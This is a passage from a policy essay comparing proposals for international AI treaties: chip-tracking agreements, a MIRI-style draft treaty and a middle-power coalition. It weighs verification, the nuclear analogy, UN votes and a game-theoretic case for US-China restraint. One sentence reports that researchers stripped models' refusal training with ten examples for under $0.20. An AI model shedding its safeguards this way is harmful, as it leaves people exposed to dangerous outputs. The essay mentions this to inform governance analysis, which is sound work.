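Treaty members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. A country that crossed agreed limits on AI research would face escalating penalties, from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, a broad embargo and finally complete economic isolation. All members would apply each penalty at the same time, so that no single member attracts all the retaliation. Because the treaty would fix the penalties in advance, members would have less to vote on later.

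The proposal also claims a right of self-defence against extremely dangerous AI research, on the ground that it amounts to an imminent armed attack. The United Nations Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and most governments would find it hard to argue that a training run meets that condition. The stronger objection is the practical one that middle powers will not bomb data centres in two countries with large nuclear arsenals, and both countries know that.

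The coalition would take its verification rules from the articles on training limits, chips and research in a treaty like MIRI's. It would have to rewrite those articles because they give American and Chinese inspectors the power to approve training runs.

The United States could also press members one at a time, as it did with the Netherlands over lithography machines. Heavy penalties for leaving might hold the group together, but they might also deter governments that fear American retaliation from joining. Whether governments join and stay would depend largely on how much they fear superintelligence, and their own laws suggest little alarm. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions are legally binding. Outside the EU, none of the twenty jurisdictions requires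 developers to have their models evaluated. A coalition would therefore demand that Washington and Beijing accept rules that most of its members have not imposed on any developer.

Forethought, a research organisation, considers a bargain that would need no new institution, in which middle powers would keep supplying the United States with chips and equipment in return for access to American frontier models. They would have to threaten credibly to sell to China instead, which Forethought admits is far outside what governments would now consider. The United States might also break the deal once its AI made it strong enough to manage without allies. Forethought therefore suggests that allies demand "kill switches" on American data centres. The technology would resemble the renewable licences that Belfield proposes for disabling smuggled chips, except that the allies would hold the switch and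 the United States would have to ask them for renewal. It is hard to imagine any American government agreeing to this while it could still get chips another way.

| | Secure Chips Agreement | November 2025 draft treaty | Middle-power coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Members | Members, with penalties for outsiders | Members, with penalties for outsiders |
| Who decides | Participating states, mainly chip exporters | The United States and China, each with a veto | Members, largely through penalties fixed in advance |
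| What suppliers must do | Track chips and refuse them to states without safeguards | Track chips, admit inspectors and stop sales to outsiders | Stop sales to outsiders, including the United States if it stays out |
| What affected states receive | A route to advanced chips | Lower risk and existing AI, but no vote | Lower risk and a chance to be founders |
| How compliance is checked | Registry, random audits and features built into chips | Declared data centres, inspectors and interviews with researchers | Methods borrowed from a treaty like MIRI's |

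### The case against the nuclear model

All three proposals rely on controlling a scarce physical input, as nuclear safeguards do. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) argues that this is a mistake. It describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others cannot get without them.

#### AI has too many uses

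Nuclear technology has one civilian use of great economic importance, generating electricity, and supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI is useful in almost every industry, so any restriction on it gives up more economic benefit. Horowitz and Kahn add that AI is not itself a weapon, even when armed forces use it.

Belfield's plan holds up fairly well against this objection because it covers so few chips and lets compliant countries buy them. The objection is more serious for the MIRI treaty, because by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10²⁴ operations to train, and most of them do ordinary work. Scher and colleagues accept the loss, reasoning that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify it. That argument depends on how likely extinction is, and a reader who puts the chance at one in a million has no reason to accept it.

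#### Software copies easily

Unlike enriched uranium, a trained model is a file that can be sent over the internet. By 2025, one website alone hosted more than two million models for anyone to download. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but Gomes cites experiments in which researchers undid that training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. Limits on large training runs would not cover such a small change.

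A limit on training can prevent a dangerous model from being built, and the best time to act is before it exists. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such a limit cannot recall a model already published. This objection therefore defeats all three proposals, but only for existing models.

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, would build the checks into the chips that run models, under a body somewhat like the IAEA. He argues that because only 30 countries have public cloud centres with the chips AI needs, a downloaded model is the most realistic way for many of the others to have AI of their own. If rich countries restrict open models and offer nothing in their place, he expects people to turn to smuggled chips and unsupervised providers. To attract countries without such centres, a treaty would have to offer them computing power as well as safety.

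#### Chips may not stay scarce

Horowitz and Kahn find no equivalent of plutonium in AI. Chips come closest, but people smuggle them, and Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make their own. Belfield replies that chip supply is more concentrated than the supply of nuclear goods. Each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three.

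The two claims are compatible, since a supply chain can be very concentrated now and much less so in ten years. Export controls provide time, and Horowitz and Kahn say the question is how to use it. If China became self-sufficient, that would weaken both Belfield's agreement and the middle-power coalition. It would weaken the MIRI treaty less, because that treaty includes China.

#### Inspectors cannot tell military AI from civilian AI

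An AI chip looks the same whatever it is doing, which is why Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the "dead zone" where states rarely reach agreements. The MIRI treaty avoids part of the problem by limiting all large training runs, whatever their purpose. Inspectors would count computing operations without having to decide whether a model is military. But the treaty does almost nothing about military AI, since a government could still put every model it already has into its drones and early-warning systems.

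The treaty also does not solve the problem of secrecy. Inspectors could examine the code and data before approving a medium-sized run, so an American defence contractor could have to show both to China. Inspectors are not allowed to take copies, but they can remember what they read. Belfield's plan protects secrets better because auditors could confirm where chips are without seeing what they compute, though the auditors would also learn less.

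#### Better methods make the limits obsolete

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations four years from now would be as capable as one trained with 81 times as many today.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a panel of experts regularly revise the limits, lowering them whenever a new model matches older ones on a broad set of tests with less computation. This would keep the limits up to date, but inspectors would soon have too much to watch. To give the same protection, the MIRI treaty's allowance of 16 unmonitored chips per owner would have to fall to about five after one year and two after two years. In the third year, a single H100 would exceed the allowance.

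For this reason, the MIRI treaty would also ban research into better training methods. If the ban slowed the annual gain in training efficiency from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.2, the unmonitored allowance would take 15 years, rather than two and a half, to shrink to one chip. Scher and colleagues concede that banning research is "normally a bad idea", but they think this ban is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills, and governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. But research ideas are easy to hide, and a state could cheat with a few dozen loyal scientists. Scher and colleagues also warn that if AI could do much of the research, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them.

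#### There may be no line to defend

A state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and Horowitz and Kahn argue that even a crude one transforms its position. AI, by contrast, becomes more useful gradually, like engines or electricity, so there is no single step for a treaty to forbid. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence might be such a step but call it "an ambiguous and unproven concept".

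The main disagreement is over whether superintelligence would give the first country to reach it a permanent advantage, or escape everyone's control. If it would do either, a treaty has something definite to prevent, and extreme measures start to look reasonable. If AI instead keeps improving gradually, the MIRI treaty and the coalition would impose enormous losses to enforce an arbitrary numerical limit. Belfield's agreement makes sense in both cases, because a state could want developers in neighboring countries to be safe without believing in superintelligence.

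MIRI has its own doubts about the nuclear comparison, and in *The Coalition* (2025) it prefers to compare its treaty to an alliance of former enemies against an urgent common threat.

| Objection | Secure Chips Agreement | November 2025 draft treaty | Middle-power coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has too many uses | Mostly survives | Survives only if the risk is very high | Survives only if the risk is very high |
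| Software copies easily | Fails for published models | Fails for published models | Fails for published models |
| Chips may not stay scarce | Survives for some years | Mostly survives, with China inside | Survives for some years, if suppliers join |
| Military use is hard to distinguish | Survives, but does not limit military use | Partly survives, but exposes secrets | Same as the treaty it borrows from |
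| Better methods erode the limits | Weakened | Survives only if the research ban works | Survives only if the research ban works |

Horowitz and Kahn prefer to copy bodies that set technical standards, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. Nearly every country belongs to it, so a similar body for AI would give affected states a seat without their having to qualify for it. Aviation standards work largely because airlines want to land abroad and governments can turn away unsafe aircraft. Countries with large markets could put the same pressure on AI companies that want to sell there. This pressure would not work on a company or an army that develops a dangerous model and does not sell it abroad.

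### What exists in late 2026

The institutions that governments have built are much weaker than any of these drafts, and they are dividing along familiar lines. Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025, brings together countries that matter to the AI supply chain, including Japan, South Korea and Britain. It promotes joint investment and secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy. It gives suppliers a hearing in Washington but gives most affected states nothing. Its founding declaration is a political statement that sets no limits on AI, so there is nothing to verify.

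China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and offered Shanghai as its headquarters. China says the organization would be open to all and would give particular help to developing countries. The proposal appeals to the states that Pax Silica leaves out, but a body that depends on Chinese money and technology may struggle to restrain Chinese developers.

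The US government has reportedly drafted a letter opposing membership of both organisations. The draft may never become policy, but if it did, it would weaken the bargaining position of countries in the middle, which can ask each group for better terms while they are free to join both. It would also make joint rules less likely. Coe and Vaynman's account of the NPT suggests that restraint spreads when the great powers refuse the same things to everyone, whereas two mutually exclusive groups would compete for members.

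In September 2024, before either organisation existed, a UN advisory body found that 118 of the UN's 193 members, most of them in the global South, had taken part in none of seven major international AI initiatives. The G7 members had taken part in all of them. Mills (2026) argues in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* that China is now exploiting this gap.

These states are taking more interest. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) reports that 128 delegations spoke about AI in the Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022. The Assembly has also created a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI that every member can attend. These give members information and some consultation, two of the forms of say described earlier.

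In late November 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 79 to 57 for a resolution on AI governance. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reports that Russia drafted it, that Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, and that the full Assembly was due to consider it in December. Brazil, India and China were among those that voted for it, according to *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял российский проект резолюции по искусственному интеллекту*, from the Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the United States and the European Union objected, and gives 47 abstentions, while the Russian reports give 42.

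The text would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian AI, and it excludes military uses. A text this mild would not normally draw 57 votes against. Some governments probably opposed it because of its sponsors, and others because it would move the subject to a forum where they are outnumbered. The 79 supporters include many states that worry about being left behind, but the vote shows how little a majority can do alone, since the leading possessor and the EU, home of the lithography industry, opposed the text.

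### Would the possessors do better on their own?

Two governments can reach a deal more easily than 193, and only the United States and China could stop most frontier development by restraining their own companies. The United States and the Soviet Union laid the groundwork for the NPT in much the same way. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that such a deal would serve both sides, because a race to superintelligence could end in war or in a system that nobody controls. On this view, each government would rather hold back than win the race, if it can verify that the other is doing the same.

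The illustrative scores below show why verification matters so much. Each score is the value of an outcome to one of the two governments.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 5 | −10 |
| Race | 2 | −5 |

If p is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 5p − 10(1 − p) and racing is worth 2p − 5(1 − p). Holding back is better only if p is above about 63 percent. If inspectors can spot a secret project early enough for the government to catch up, being deceived means a loss of 6 instead of 10, and holding back is better as long as p is above 25 percent. The threshold falls because being deceived does less harm, even though the rival is no more honest than before.

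If winning the race were worth more than 5, racing would be the better choice against a rival certain to hold back, and inspections alone would not be enough. Governments that expect to control superintelligence may well value winning that highly.

One recent test of what possessors of frontier AI do without outside pressure came in September 2026, when the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made new commitments as part of a proposed slowdown, which several experts assess in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). These leaders know better than anyone what their companies are building, so their willingness to discuss slowing down is informative. But they can speak only for their own companies, and their voluntary promises give other governments no right to check compliance. A company that sees a competitor pull ahead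 also has a strong reason to abandon its promise.

On 19 November, Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen. The columnist Gideon Rachman wrote in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) that "nothing of significance was agreed", but found the meeting chilling. He thinks American and Chinese dominance of AI will make smaller nations more dependent than they already are. RSIS (2026) notes that the 2026 REAIM summit had already been the first whose final document neither the United States nor China endorsed.

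One failed summit does not rule out a later deal. The negotiations that led to the 1991 START treaty on nuclear arsenals took nine years, with interruptions. AI negotiators may not have that long. If training methods keep becoming three times as efficient each year, a limit on training computation proposed at the start of nine years of talks would, by the end, allow models that would originally have required almost 20,000 times that limit.

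A deal between possessors would also reflect only their interests. Like the five nuclear-weapon states at the 2026 NPT conference, the United States and China might set aside their disputes to avoid binding themselves. They could agree to keep advanced AI from everyone else while exempting their own armed forces. Other countries would probably still be better off than in an unrestrained race, but they would have no way to improve the terms.

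Supplier states would have one opportunity to bargain for a seat on the council. The United States and China could not verify a limit on training without knowing where new chips go, and those chips come from factories in Taiwan and South Korea that use Dutch and Japanese machines. The United States could compel some of these firms to report to it, but China would be unlikely to trust records that only the United States had collected. Supplier governments that are not rivals of either country could offer to keep the registry themselves in return for a seat.
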